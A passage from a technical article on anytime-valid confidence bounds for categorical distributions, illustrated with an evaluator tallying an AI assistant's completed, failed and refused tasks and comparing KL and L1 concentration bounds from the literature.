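# Anytime-valid confidence bounds for a categorical distribution, and when to stop an evaluation

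## Estimating outcome frequencies while the samples are still arriving

A categorical distribution assigns a probability to each of a fixed number of mutually exclusive outcomes. To estimate these probabilities, an experimenter repeats a trial n times and divides the count of each outcome by n. Classical error bounds describe how far the resulting shares are likely to lie from the true probabilities, but they are valid only if the experimenter fixed n before the first trial. Anytime-valid bounds, also called time-uniform bounds, hold at every sample size simultaneously, so the experimenter can inspect the data after each trial and stop at any point without losing the error guarantee.

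Suppose an evaluator gives an AI assistant 1,000 tasks and sorts each run into one of k = 3 outcomes. The assistant completes 700 tasks, fails 200 and refuses 100. The true distribution p = (p_1, p_2, p_3), which is unknown to the evaluator, gives the probability of each outcome. The runs are independent draws from the same p. The empirical distribution p̂_n is the observed share of each outcome among the first n runs; at n = 1,000 it equals (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The evaluator sets the error level, the largest probability they will accept that the bound ever fails, to δ = 0.05. The bound must limit how far p can be from p̂_n, even though the evaluator watched the counts grow and might have stopped at 400 runs or continued to 5,000.

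Runs cost money, so it is useful to check the results as they arrive. If the assistant is refusing nearly everything, fifty runs are enough to show it, but if its refusal rate is one percentage point above the permitted level, even thousands may not be enough. Lindon and Malek, in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, describe the same tension in online experiments, where companies want to detect large effects early and small effects eventually. A test that allows only one look at the data can't do both.

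### Two measures of error

The L1 error adds up the absolute differences between observed and true shares:

L1 = Σ_i |p̂_i − p_i|.

The L1 distance between the candidate p = (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) and the observed shares (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20. Half of this, 0.10, is the total variation distance, which *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences* (Manole and Ramdas, 2023) defines as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Here "done" has the largest gap, 0.70 against 0.60. A bound on the L1 error therefore limits the error on every outcome and every group of outcomes, such as "failed or refused", at the same time.

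The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weighs the differences by ratio:

KL(p̂_n‖p) = Σ_i p̂_i log(p̂_i/p_i),

with natural logarithms and the convention that an outcome with p̂_i = 0 contributes nothing. For the same candidate the three terms are 0.1079, −0.0446 and −0.0405, which sum to 0.0227. The number looks abstract, but it has an exact meaning in terms of likelihood. If p is the true distribution, the probability of the particular sequence of outcomes the evaluator saw is the product of the p_i, each raised to the power of its count. No distribution makes that sequence more probable than p̂_n itself does, and the ratio between the two probabilities is exp(n · KL(p̂_n‖p)). With n = 1,000 the exponent is 22.7, so the observed shares explain the data about seven billion times better than the candidate does. A gap of ten percentage points is a great deal after 1,000 runs.

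KL divergence is also far more sensitive than L1 error to rare outcomes. Suppose one run in the 1,000 had crashed the machine, and a candidate distribution gives crashes a probability of one in a billion but matches the relative proportions of the other outcomes. The L1 error is only 0.002. The KL divergence is 0.0128, more than half its value in the example above. It should be that large, because even a single crash is strong evidence against a probability of one in a billion.

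A bound on the KL divergence always yields a bound on the L1 error, through Pinsker's inequality:

L1 ≤ √(2 KL(p̂_n‖p)).

To prove Pinsker's inequality, split the outcomes into those whose observed share exceeds p_i and the rest, and merge each group into one outcome. Merging leaves the L1 error unchanged and can only lower the KL divergence, so it is enough to prove the inequality for two outcomes, the first with observed share a and true probability b. As b moves away from a, the KL divergence changes at the rate (b − a)/(b(1 − b)). Since b(1 − b) never exceeds 1/4, that rate is at least 4|b − a| in size, and integrating from a to b gives KL ≥ 2(a − b)². With two outcomes the L1 error is 2|a − b|, so KL ≥ L1²/2. For the candidate above, this bounds the L1 error by √(2 × 0.0227) = 0.213, close to the actual 0.200. For the crash, the bound is 0.16, while the actual error is 0.002. How loose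 the bound is depends on which outcomes account for the differences.

Unlike the L1 error, the KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. For the same candidate, KL(p̂_n‖p) is 0.0227 and KL(p‖p̂_n) is 0.0241. This difference is small, but KL(p‖p̂_n) becomes infinite whenever an outcome with p_i > 0 has not yet occurred, because p̂_i = 0 then appears in the denominator. This always happens after the first run, when p̂_1 puts all its weight on one outcome, and it can continue for a long time. If the assistant crashes once in 1,000 runs on average, 37% of evaluations of 1,000 runs contain no crash (0.999 to the power 1,000), and KL(p‖p̂_n) is infinite in each of them. Manole and Ramdas note more generally that divergences of this family are not very informative when the first distribution puts weight where the second has none. KL(p̂_n‖p) avoids the problem because an outcome that has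 occurred must have had a positive probability. It is also the direction that appears in the likelihood ratio.

### What repeated looks do to an ordinary interval

For 700 completions in 1,000 runs, a standard 95% interval for the completion rate is 0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 67.2% to 72.8%. The 95% figure applies when the evaluator fixes 1,000 runs in advance and computes the interval once. It does not apply when the evaluator also computes an interval at run 500 and would stop there if the result looked decisive.

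We write z_500 for the error of the observed rate after 500 runs, in units of its standard error, and z′ for the same quantity in the second 500 runs alone. Both are roughly standard normal and independent, and the standardized error after all 1,000 runs is (z_500 + z′)/√2. The first interval misses the true rate when z_500 lies outside ±1.96, which has probability 5.0%. The probability that the first interval contains the true rate and the second misses it is 3.3%, so at least one interval misses with probability 8.3%. The same calculation extends to more equally spaced looks, and the table compares the results with 1 − 0.95^m, the rate for m looks that each use entirely fresh data.

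| Looks | Fresh data each time | Accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 14.2% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 19.3% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 24.8% |

The error grows more slowly when each look uses the accumulated data than when it uses fresh data, because successive looks share most of their runs, but it still nearly triples by the fifth look. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Sequential Testing of Multinomial Hypotheses with Applications to Detecting Implementation Errors*, cite the same figure, 0.14 for five looks, from a 1969 paper by Armitage, McPherson and Rowe.

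Lindon and Malek also simulated the extreme case of testing after every observation. They generated 100 datasets in which two outcomes were equally likely. After each observation up to n = 1,000, they applied the chi-squared test, the usual check of whether counts fit a given set of probabilities, at the 0.05 level. The test wrongly rejected the true 50/50 split at some point in 44 of the 100 datasets, while their own sequential test did so in 2. With only 100 datasets, the 44% rate is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, but it is still far above the nominal 5%. In a later, larger simulation, they report 654 wrong rejections for the chi-squared test and 37 for theirs. The caption gives 10,000 repetitions, but that would make the chi-squared test's false rejection rate 6.5%, below the rate for just two evenly spaced tests. A total of 1,000 would fit the theory much better.

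Other standard tests perform no better. *Rapid Regression Detection*, a study of software releases, compared two streams of identically distributed measurements, testing after every new pair.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports 100 such simulations at the 0.05 level. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney tests, two common ways of comparing samples, raised 64 and 57 false alarms, and a sequential test raised none. Zero is less surprising than it looks, because a test that keeps its chance of a false alarm below 5% over an unlimited future must have a smaller chance over any finite period.

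A tester who keeps checking a running average against a fixed threshold will eventually get a false alarm. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average's error, measured in standard errors, repeatedly returns to a size of about √(2 log log n), which grows very slowly but eventually exceeds any fixed threshold, including 1.96. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), on continuous monitoring of online experiments, concludes that a tester who stops the first time a p-value falls below a fixed threshold can reach an error rate of 100%. Its simulations show that the error rate is already severely inflated at 10,000 observations.

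The problem is worse than a loss of accuracy when the evaluator uses the interval to decide when to stop. Suppose the assistant's true completion rate is 70%, and the evaluator stops as soon as the interval excludes 70%. Whenever this rule ends the evaluation, the reported interval excludes the true rate. An evaluator can follow the same rule in good faith by planning to stop once the result is clear.

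### Confidence sequences and stopping times

The remedy is to ask for more from the start. A confidence sequence is a sequence of sets C_1, C_2, …, one per sample size, each computed from the data so far, such that

P(p ∈ C_n for all n ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Time-uniform, Nonparametric, Nonasymptotic Confidence Sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition and traces the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967. The definition puts "for all n" inside the probability. An ordinary interval only satisfies P(p ∈ C_n) ≥ 1 − δ for each n separately. With δ = 0.05, a different 5% of evaluations can miss p at each sample size, so the share that miss it at least once can grow well above 5%. With a confidence sequence, at least 95% of evaluations have intervals that contain p at every sample size.

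For a categorical distribution, a convenient choice is C_n = {p : KL(p̂_n‖p) ≤ r_n}, where the radius r_n shrinks as n grows. The L1 error can replace the KL divergence. If r_1000 were 0.02, the evaluator could rule out p = (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), because KL(p̂_1000‖p) is 0.0227. Such a set constrains all k probabilities jointly, whereas separate 95% intervals for "done", "failed" and "refused" would need a correction for the number of intervals even if the evaluator checked the data only once.

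The stronger guarantee requires somewhat wider intervals. For the mean of a single quantity, Howard and colleagues found a confidence sequence that stayed within twice the width of the ordinary fixed-sample interval while the sample size grew by five orders of magnitude.

A stopping time is a rule for ending the sampling in which the decision to stop after n outcomes depends only on those n outcomes. Examples are "stop after 1,000 runs", "stop at the hundredth refusal" and "stop when the interval for the completion rate is narrower than four percentage points". "Stop just before the next failure" is not a stopping time, because it depends on the outcome of the next run.

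Coverage at all sample sizes simultaneously is equivalent to coverage at every stopping time. To prove one direction, suppose the evaluator stops at τ and C_τ misses p. Then C_n misses p for at least one n, which happens with probability at most δ under a confidence sequence.

For the other direction, assume that P(A_τ) ≤ δ for every stopping time τ, and consider the rule that stops at the first n where C_n misses p, or after N runs if that comes first. The evaluator could not carry out this rule because p is unknown, but it is still a valid stopping time, since p is fixed and the first n outcomes determine whether C_n contains it. Under this rule, the final set misses p exactly when at least one of C_1, …, C_N does, so the probability that any of the first N sets misses p is at most δ. This holds for every N, so the probability that any set in the infinite sequence misses p is also at most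 δ.

Howard and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version, in which the guarantee extends to any random time, including times chosen with hindsight. An evaluator can finish all 1,000 runs, go back through the log and report the set from run 640 because it looks best, and the chance of an error is still at most 5%. Sampling may also end for reasons outside the data, such as a budget cut. The guarantee covers only one stream of runs. Someone who keeps discarding the stream and starting again until a good result appears has conducted several evaluations, each with up to a 5% chance of error.

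With probability at least 1 − δ, all the sets contain p simultaneously, so their intersection does too, and the evaluator may keep the narrowest limits obtained so far. If the intersection becomes empty, either a 5% event has occurred or p has been changing during the evaluation. Howard and colleagues regard drift in p as the likely explanation in practice.

### Test martingales and Ville's inequality

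Constructing a confidence sequence requires some quantity whose entire future path is under control. A test martingale is such a quantity. For a hypothesis about p, it is a nonnegative process M_0, M_1, M_2, … that starts at M_0 = 1 and satisfies

E[M_n | first n − 1 samples] = M_{n−1}

if the hypothesis is true. If the left side is at most M_{n−1}, the process is a test supermartingale, and everything below applies to it as well.

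The standard picture is a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Let the hypothesis be p = (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), and let a sceptic, who believes before the first run that the probabilities are q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), start with one dollar. After each run the sceptic's wealth is multiplied by q_i/p_i, where i is the outcome that occurred. A completed task multiplies it by 1.167, a failure by 0.8 and a refusal by 0.667. If the hypothesis is true, the expected factor is 0.60 × 1.167 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.667 = 1, so the game is fair and the wealth is a test martingale. If the sceptic is right, the logarithm of the wealth grows by KL(q‖p) = 0.0227 per run on average, which multiplies the dollar by 20 after about 130 runs. Great wealth is thus evidence against the hypothesis, and Ville's inequality measures how strong that evidence is:

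P(M_n ≥ 1/δ for some n) ≤ δ.

At δ = 0.05, a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and cannot borrow has at most a one in twenty chance of ever holding twenty dollars, however long the game goes on.

For the proof, which *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on the analysis of rare events, writes out line by line, let τ be the first n with M_n ≥ 1/δ, and let the gambler quit at τ or after N rounds, whichever comes first. Whether the gambler still plays in round n depends only on the earlier rounds, and given those, the expected gain from round n is at most zero. The expected final wealth is therefore at most 1. If τ ≤ N, the final wealth is at least 1/δ; otherwise it is at least zero. Hence

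1 ≥ E[M_min(τ,N)] ≥ (1/δ) · P(τ ≤ N),

and P(τ ≤ N) ≤ δ. The bound does not depend on N, so letting N grow without limit proves the inequality.

The second step needs nonnegativity because a gambler who could go into debt could reach twenty dollars almost surely, by borrowing and betting until they got there. For a single n fixed in advance, Ville's inequality reduces to Markov's inequality, P(M_n ≥ 1/δ) ≤ δ. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) notes that Ville's inequality is strictly stronger, since it bounds the maximum over all n instead of the value at one n. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) shows that the expected wealth is also at most 1 at every stopping time, however late. If the evaluator commits to not looking before sample m, *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative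 supermartingales* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023) shows that the probability of reaching 1/δ at m or later is at most δ · E[min(M_m, 1/δ)], which never exceeds δ and can be smaller.

Ville proved the inequality in his 1939 doctoral thesis, as a result about the wealth of gambling strategies. Darling and Robbins in 1967, and Robbins alone in 1970, brought it into statistics by applying it to mixtures of likelihood ratios, which gave confidence sequences.

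A confidence sequence follows directly from Ville's inequality. Each candidate p has its own test martingale M_n(p), and the set C_n contains the candidates with M_n(p) < 1/δ. The true p leaves this set only if its martingale reaches 1/δ, which happens with probability at most δ over the entire evaluation. Testing infinitely many other candidates requires no correction, because excluding a false candidate is not an error.

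The sceptic above was lucky to choose in advance a q that matched the shares the 1,000 runs would produce. Substituting the observed shares p̂_n for q after the fact turns the wealth into exp(n · KL(p̂_n‖p)), the likelihood ratio from before, but it makes the game unfair. After a single run with outcome i, p̂_1 puts all its weight on i and the wealth is 1/p_i, whose expected value is Σ_i p_i × (1/p_i) = k. With three outcomes, the sceptic expects to triple the stake in the first round, when a fair game would give no expected gain, so Ville's inequality does not apply. A valid bound on KL(p̂_n‖p) has to correct for this hindsight, either by counting the ways the data could have turned out or, as in the multinomial test of Lindon and Malek, by spreading the initial dollar over all possible q before the first run.

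## Bounding the error at one fixed sample size

Suppose the evaluator commits to n = 1,000 runs in advance and computes a bound once, at the end. They need a radius ε such that KL(p̂_n‖p) is at least ε with probability at most δ. Because they don't know p, this must hold for every p. The next two sections extend such bounds to all sample sizes at once.

The oldest general method, which counts the ways the data could have turned out, gives a radius of 0.0161 in the running example. Work published since 2019 has reduced this to 0.0077. For comparison, the exact radius for a fixed p and very large n is about 0.0030 when scaled to 1,000 runs.

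### The method of types

A type is a possible vector of outcome counts. With n = 1,000 samples and k = 3 outcomes, (700, 200, 100) is one type and (701, 199, 100) is another. We can count the types by drawing the n samples as a row of dots and separating the k outcomes with k − 1 bars. Each type corresponds to one arrangement of these n + k − 1 symbols, so there are C(n+k−1, k−1) types. In the example, that is C(1002, 2) = 501,501, far fewer than the 3^1000 possible sequences of outcomes.

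The next step bounds the probability of a single type. Take any sequence with observed shares p̂. As the first section showed, its probability under p is exp(−n · KL(p̂‖p)) times its probability under p̂ itself. All sequences of one type have the same counts, so the same factor applies to the whole type:

P_p(type) = exp(−n · KL(p̂‖p)) · P_p̂(type).

The last term is a probability, so it is at most 1, and the type has probability at most exp(−n · KL(p̂‖p)) under p.

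The event KL(p̂_n‖p) ≥ ε consists of some of the types, each with probability at most exp(−nε). Adding them up gives

P(KL(p̂_n‖p) ≥ ε) ≤ C(n+k−1, k−1) · exp(−nε).

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the radius

ε = (log C(n+k−1, k−1) + log(1/δ)) / n.

In the example this is (13.13 + 3.00)/1,000 = 0.0161, where 13.13 comes from the number of types and only 3.00 from the error level.

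Suppose the assistant completes a task with probability 0.7 and the evaluator runs three tasks. With k = 2 outcomes and n = 3 tasks, there are C(4, 1) = 4 types, few enough to check by hand.

| Completed, not completed | KL | Probability of the type | exp(−3 · KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 0.357 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| 2, 1 | 0.003 | 0.441 | 0.992 |
| 1, 2 | 0.285 | 0.189 | 0.425 |
| 0, 3 | 1.204 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

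The bound is exact for the first and last types, which contain one sequence each. For the two mixed types it is too large by a factor of 9/4, because a distribution with shares of 2/3 and 1/3 produces its own type with probability only 4/9. At ε = 1.2, only the last type counts as a large error, and it has probability 0.027. The bound on the probability of a large error is 4 · exp(−3.6) = 0.109.

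Many texts use a cruder bound on the number of types. Each of the k category counts takes one of n + 1 values, so there are at most (n+1)^k types. The last count follows from the others, which reduces the bound to (n+1)^(k−1). *Lecture 14*, from a Stanford course on information theory (Weissman, Diamandis and colleagues, 2018), uses (n+1)^(k−1). *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues, 2026) uses (n+1)^k in a method for finding the best of several treatments from few samples, so its stopping threshold is higher than necessary. In the running example, the radius is 0.0161 with the exact count, 0.0168 with (n+1)^(k−1) and 0.0237 with (n+1)^k. The candidate p = (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) from the first section has a KL divergence of 0.0227, so the evaluator can reject it with the exact count but not with (n+1)^k.

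### Why the count is so loose

The method of types gives the right exponent. Weissman and colleagues show that a type has probability at least exp(−n · KL) divided by (n+1)^(k−1), so the upper and lower bounds differ only by a power of n. If ε stays fixed while n grows, the exponential soon outweighs any such power. But an evaluator fixes δ and wants ε to shrink, so nε stays small and the power of n dominates the result.

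To see how large nε really has to be, expand the KL divergence around p. For shares close to p,

2n · KL(p̂_n‖p) ≈ Σ_i (count_i − np_i)² / (np_i),

which is the statistic of the chi-squared test. When n is large, it behaves like the sum of k − 1 squared independent standard normal variables. One degree of freedom is missing because the counts must add up to n. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, include a proof of this limit, which goes back to Wilks in 1938. With three outcomes there are two degrees of freedom, and the limiting tail has a very simple form:

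P(KL(p̂_n‖p) ≥ ε) → exp(−nε), with nε held fixed.

Setting this limit to 0.05 gives nε = log 20 = 3.00, so the radius is 0.0030. The method of types gives a bound with the same exponential, but with a coefficient of 501,501 instead of 1.

The missing factor comes from two shortcuts. Suppose p is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The first shortcut replaced P_p̂(type) by 1. For the type (700, 200, 100), this probability is about 1/743, because even the best-fitting distribution spreads its probability over many neighbouring types. The second treated every type as if it lay exactly at distance ε, when nearly all of them are much further away. Only about 2,200 of the 501,501 types have n · KL below 3, and together they have about 95% of the probability. Above 3, each unit interval of n · KL, such as 3 to 4, contains roughly 743 types. Each type has probability of about exp(−n · KL)/743, so the two 743s cancel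 in the sum and leave exp(−nε).

Undoing the first shortcut alone already helps. If the sum keeps P_p̂(type) for every type, the factor in front of exp(−nε) becomes

Σ over all types of P_p̂(type),

which is also the expected value of exp(n · KL(p̂_n‖p)), the wealth of the sceptic who picks q with hindsight. After one run with three outcomes it is 3, as in the first section. After 1,000 runs it is 1,040, whatever p is, as long as every outcome is possible. Guo and Richardson (2020), in *Chernoff-Type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy*, give an exact formula for this sum and prove that it is always smaller than the number of types. For fixed k and large n it grows roughly as the square root of that number. The radius falls from 0.0161 to 0.0099.

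The chi-squared limit is only an approximation, and it can understate the probability of a large divergence. In ten tosses of a fair coin, all ten land the same way with probability 2/1,024, or 0.20%. The chi-squared limit puts the probability of a divergence at least this large at 0.02%, about a tenth of the true value. A large n is not enough to make the limit safe, because its accuracy depends on the expected counts np_i. If an outcome has probability 1/1,000, its count after 1,000 runs is still far from normally distributed.

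### Two outcomes

With only two outcomes there is a bound that does not grow with n at all. Let b be the true completion rate, and let a sceptic bet on a higher rate a. The sceptic's wealth after n runs increases with the share of completed tasks, and at a share of exactly a it equals exp(n · KL), where the divergence is between the two-outcome distributions with rates a and b. The expected wealth is 1, so by Markov's inequality the observed share reaches a with probability at most exp(−n · KL). The same argument works for shares below b. Choosing the two values of a at which the divergence equals ε gives

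P(KL(p̂_n‖p) ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−nε) for k = 2.

Mardia and colleagues point out that no smaller constant works for every p and ε. For a fair coin and ε = log 2, the event is that all n tosses agree, which has probability 2 · 2^(−n), equal to the bound. With this bound, an evaluator who records only "done" or "not done" over 1,000 runs gets a radius of log(40)/1,000 = 0.0037, compared with 0.0099 from counting the 1,001 types.

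With two outcomes, p̂ can only be too high or too low, so the argument needs just one bet for each case. It does not carry over directly to three outcomes, because the observed shares can then differ from p in a continuum of directions.

### Agrawal's bound: from k outcomes to two

Agrawal (2019), in *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy*, avoids the problem by splitting the outcomes one at a time. First ask whether a run was a refusal, and then, if it was not, whether the assistant completed or failed the task. The KL divergence splits in the same way, by the chain rule:

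KL(p̂‖p) = KL(refused or not) + (1 − p̂_3) · KL(done or failed, among the rest).

For the observed shares (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the candidate (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), the first term is 0.0109 and the second is 0.9 × 0.0131 = 0.0118. They add up to 0.0227, as before.

Agrawal applies this to the moment generating function of n · KL, the expected value of exp(λn · KL) as a function of λ. Taking λ below 1 tempers the hindsight wealth, whose expected value grows without limit as n increases when λ = 1. Given the number of refusals, the remaining runs are again independent draws, now from two outcomes. The factor 1 − p̂_3 in the chain rule turns n into the number of remaining runs, so the second term has exactly the same form as the first, with a smaller n. If two outcomes satisfy

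E[exp(λn · KL)] ≤ 1/(1 − λ) for every n and p,

then three outcomes satisfy the bound with the right side squared. Repeating the split gives the power k − 1 for k outcomes.

It remains to prove the inequality for two outcomes. Let P_b(i) be the probability of i completions in n runs at completion rate b. Since exp(n · KL) = P_{i/n}(i)/P_b(i), the expected value is

Σ_i P_b(i)^(1−λ) · P_{i/n}(i)^λ.

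The logarithm of P_b(i) is concave in b, so each term is at most the probability of i completions at the averaged rate (1 − λ)b + λi/n. The surprise is that the sum of these probabilities does not depend on b. For n = 1 the two terms are 1 − (1 − λ)b and (1 − λ)b + λ, which add up to 1 + λ. Agrawal proves the general case by induction and finds that the sum is

Σ_m n!/(n^m (n−m)!) · λ^m, for m from 0 to n.

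No coefficient exceeds 1, so the sum is at most 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ).

Markov's inequality then turns the result into a tail bound:

P(KL(p̂_n‖p) ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε) · (1 − λ)^(−(k−1)).

The best choice is λ = 1 − (k−1)/(nε), which is positive only if ε > (k−1)/n. Substituting it gives Agrawal's bound:

P(KL(p̂_n‖p) ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−nε) · (eεn/(k−1))^(k−1), for ε > (k−1)/n.

This bound depends on n only through the product nε. For k = 3 and δ = 0.05, the solution is nε = 7.69 at every sample size, so the radius ε after 1,000 runs is 0.0077. The method of types gives a radius of 0.0161 after 1,000 runs, which this bound reaches after 477.

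Agrawal's radius is larger than the chi-squared limit of 0.0030 for two reasons. The first is that his exponent is twice that of the limiting moment generating function, (1 − λ)^(−(k−1)/2). The second is Markov's inequality, which would give a radius of 0.0057 even with the limiting exponent and so accounts for more than half of the gap. The limiting exponent does not give a valid bound for every n and p, and Agrawal gives a counterexample with two tosses of a fair coin. For two outcomes, he conjectures that 2/√(1 − λ) − 1 can replace 1/(1 − λ), which would lower the radius in the example to 0.0069.

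### Improvements for particular ranges of n and k

Mardia and colleagues use the same chain rule, but apply it directly to the tail probability. They start from the factor 2 for two outcomes and add one outcome at a time, and each addition multiplies the factor in front of exp(−nε) by something of order √n. For fixed k the factor therefore grows as n^((k−2)/2), where the number of types grows as n^(k−1). For three outcomes their proof gives

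P(KL(p̂_n‖p) ≥ ε) ≤ 3(1 + (e/2)√n) · exp(−nε).

At n = 1,000 the factor is 132 (their general theorem, which has a slightly larger constant, gives 168), and the radius is 0.0079, slightly larger than Agrawal's at δ = 0.05. At stricter error levels, below about δ = 0.03 in the example, Agrawal's radius is the larger one, because only Agrawal's factor grows with nε.

They also prove a bound for small k whose factor does not depend on n:

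P(KL(p̂_n‖p) ≥ ε) ≤ 2(k−1) · exp(−nε/(k−1)).

This bound falls below 1 at a smaller ε than the one in their main theorem when k is at most about (0.8n)^(1/3), which is nine outcomes for 1,000 runs. However, its exponent is weaker by a factor of k − 1. In the example, the radius is 0.0088.

Guo and Richardson improve Agrawal's bound by working with all k outcomes at once. In place of (1 − λ)^(−(k−1)) they use the polynomial

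G(λ) = Σ_m n!/(n^m (n−m)!) · C(m+k−2, k−2) · λ^m,

and choose the λ between 0 and 1 that minimizes exp(−λnε) · G(λ). The polynomial is always smaller than Agrawal's expression and approaches it as n grows, so the new bound is always tighter, though an evaluator has to find λ numerically. With k = 3 and n = 1,000 the gain is negligible, from 0.00769 to 0.00766. In the settings they plot, with 6 and 20 outcomes, their bound is tighter than that of Mardia and colleagues up to some size of deviation and looser beyond it. For very large deviations the best λ is 1, and at λ = 1 their factor is the smaller of the two only when n is small.

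The table gives the radii for the running example, with a stricter error level alongside.

| Bound on KL(p̂_n‖p), n = 1,000, k = 3 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Types, counted as (n+1)^k | 0.0237 | 0.0276 |
| Types, exact count | 0.0161 | 0.0200 |
| Guo and Richardson, λ = 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0139 |
| Mardia and colleagues, small k | 0.0088 | 0.0166 |
| Mardia and colleagues, three outcomes | 0.0079 | 0.0118 |
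| Agrawal | 0.0077 | 0.0126 |
| Guo and Richardson, best λ | 0.0077 | 0.0125 |
| Chi-squared limit (no guarantee) | 0.0030 | 0.0069 |

The differences are much larger when k is comparable to n or exceeds it. For example, if we draw two samples from a uniform distribution over 100 outcomes, the KL divergence is log 50 when the samples differ and log 100 when they agree, so it is always at least log 50. At ε = log 50, exp(−nε) is 1/2,500. Guo and Richardson's factor at λ = 1 is 2,575, which gives a bound of 1.03, when the true probability is 1. Agrawal's bound is correct but useless here, because it requires nε > 99 and n · KL cannot exceed 9.2.

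Mardia and colleagues state their main theorem for all n and k from 2 upwards, but it fails in this example. Their factor is about 48, which would put the probability of an event that is certain to happen at no more than 2%. The theorem fails because one step of the proof replaces a sum over the possible counts of one outcome with an integral and loses the term for a count of zero. That term equals 1, which is too large to omit when k is large relative to n. The step is sound when n is at least in the hundreds and k is no more than a few percent of n, so the figures for 1,000 runs and three outcomes still hold. Outside that range, Guo and Richardson's bound is safer.

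Guo and Richardson illustrate the case of many outcomes with 2,029 butterflies from 435 species that the naturalist Corbet trapped in Malaya. They bound the share of the population that belongs to species he had not seen. Treating all unseen species as one further outcome, so that k = 436, they find that n · KL stays below 481 with 95% confidence, compared with 488 from Agrawal's bound and 1,148 from the method of types. Guo and Richardson report that the unseen share is at most 34.6%, but the exact solution to their optimization problem is 1 − exp(−481.2/2,029), which is 21.1%. The 95% confidence level is also somewhat overstated, because Corbet could not have known k before he had counted the species.

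For such large k, most of the radius comes from the mean of KL(p̂_n‖p), and the variation around that mean is much smaller. When p is uniform and n is at least 15k, the mean is at least about (k−1)/(2n), so no valid radius can be much smaller than that. Agrawal (2022), in *Finite-sample concentration of the empirical relative entropy around its mean*, proves that the variance is at most 8k/n², so the standard deviation is at most of order √k/n, and confirms a conjecture of Mardia and colleagues about the tails. The constants are too large for the result to help with three outcomes. Combined with the known upper bound on the mean, (k−1)/n, it gives a radius of about 0.018 in the running example, which is larger than the radius from the method of types.

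### A direct bound on the L1 error

Pinsker's inequality converts any of these radii into a bound on the L1 error. Agrawal's radius of 0.0077 gives √(2 × 0.0077) = 0.124. A direct argument using only the two-outcome bound gives a tighter bound.

For a set A of outcomes, write p̂(A) and p(A) for its observed share and true probability. As the first section noted, half the L1 error is the largest gap between the two over all sets:

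L1 = 2 · max over A of (p̂(A) − p(A)).

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the differences p̂_i − p_i add up to zero. If the positive differences total S, the negative ones total −S, and the L1 error is 2S. If A is the set of all outcomes with positive differences, then p̂(A) − p(A) = S, and no other set gives a larger value.

So if the L1 error is at least ε, then p̂(A) exceeds p(A) by at least ε/2 for some A. For any one set, each run either falls in A or does not, so the one-sided two-outcome bound applies. The proof of Pinsker's inequality in the first section showed that the two-outcome divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the rates. Hence

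P(p̂(A) − p(A) ≥ ε/2) ≤ exp(−2n(ε/2)²) = exp(−nε²/2),

which is Hoeffding's inequality for a share. There are 2^k sets of outcomes. The empty set and the full set never show any difference, and adding up the probabilities for the others gives

P(L1 ≥ ε) ≤ (2^k − 2) · exp(−nε²/2).

Weissman and four colleagues published this bound in 2003, and Mardia and colleagues restate it. With three outcomes there are six sets to consider, and the radius is √(2 · log(6/0.05)/1,000) = 0.098. With 95% confidence, the observed shares of all outcomes and groups of outcomes are then simultaneously within 4.9 percentage points of their true probabilities. If p is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the smallest sufficient radius is about 0.06 by a normal approximation, so Weissman's bound is roughly 1.6 times as wide as necessary.

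Part of that slack comes from treating every set as if its probability were 1/2, where a share varies most. Weissman and colleagues have a sharper version that depends on p. Let π be the largest value of min(p(A), 1 − p(A)) over all sets A, and let

φ(π) = log((1 − π)/π) / (1 − 2π), with φ(1/2) = 2.

The exponent nε²/2 then becomes nφ(π)ε²/4. For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), π is 0.3 and φ is 2.12, which lowers the radius only from 0.098 to 0.095. For an assistant that completes 99% of its tasks, π is 0.01 and the radius drops to 0.064. The evaluator can use this version without knowing p. To build a confidence set, the evaluator tests each candidate p separately, so each candidate may have its own radius.

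The number of sets doubles with each additional outcome, so for large k the radius grows roughly as √(1.39k/n). Mardia and colleagues combine their KL bound with a matching refinement of Pinsker's inequality and report an improvement over Weissman's bound once k exceeds about 0.8n. Their proof has the gap described above in that range, so the improvement is not established. Using Guo and Richardson's bound in place of theirs in the same argument gives a radius that grows more slowly with k than Weissman's when k is far above n.

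## Extending the bound to every sample size with a union bound

Each radius in the previous section holds at one sample size that the evaluator fixed in advance. The simplest way to make the radii hold together is to divide the error level among the sample sizes. Size n receives the share

δ_n = δ/(n(n+1)),

and the evaluator computes the radius at n with δ_n in place of δ. Because 1/(n(n+1)) = 1/n − 1/(n+1), the shares add up to exactly δ. The probability that the bound fails at some n is at most the sum of the probabilities that it fails at each n (the union bound), and therefore at most δ. The shares 6δ/(π²n²) also work, because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6.

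At n = 1,000 the share is about one in twenty million, which adds log(1,000 × 1,001) = 13.82 to the numerator of the radius. The method of types now gives

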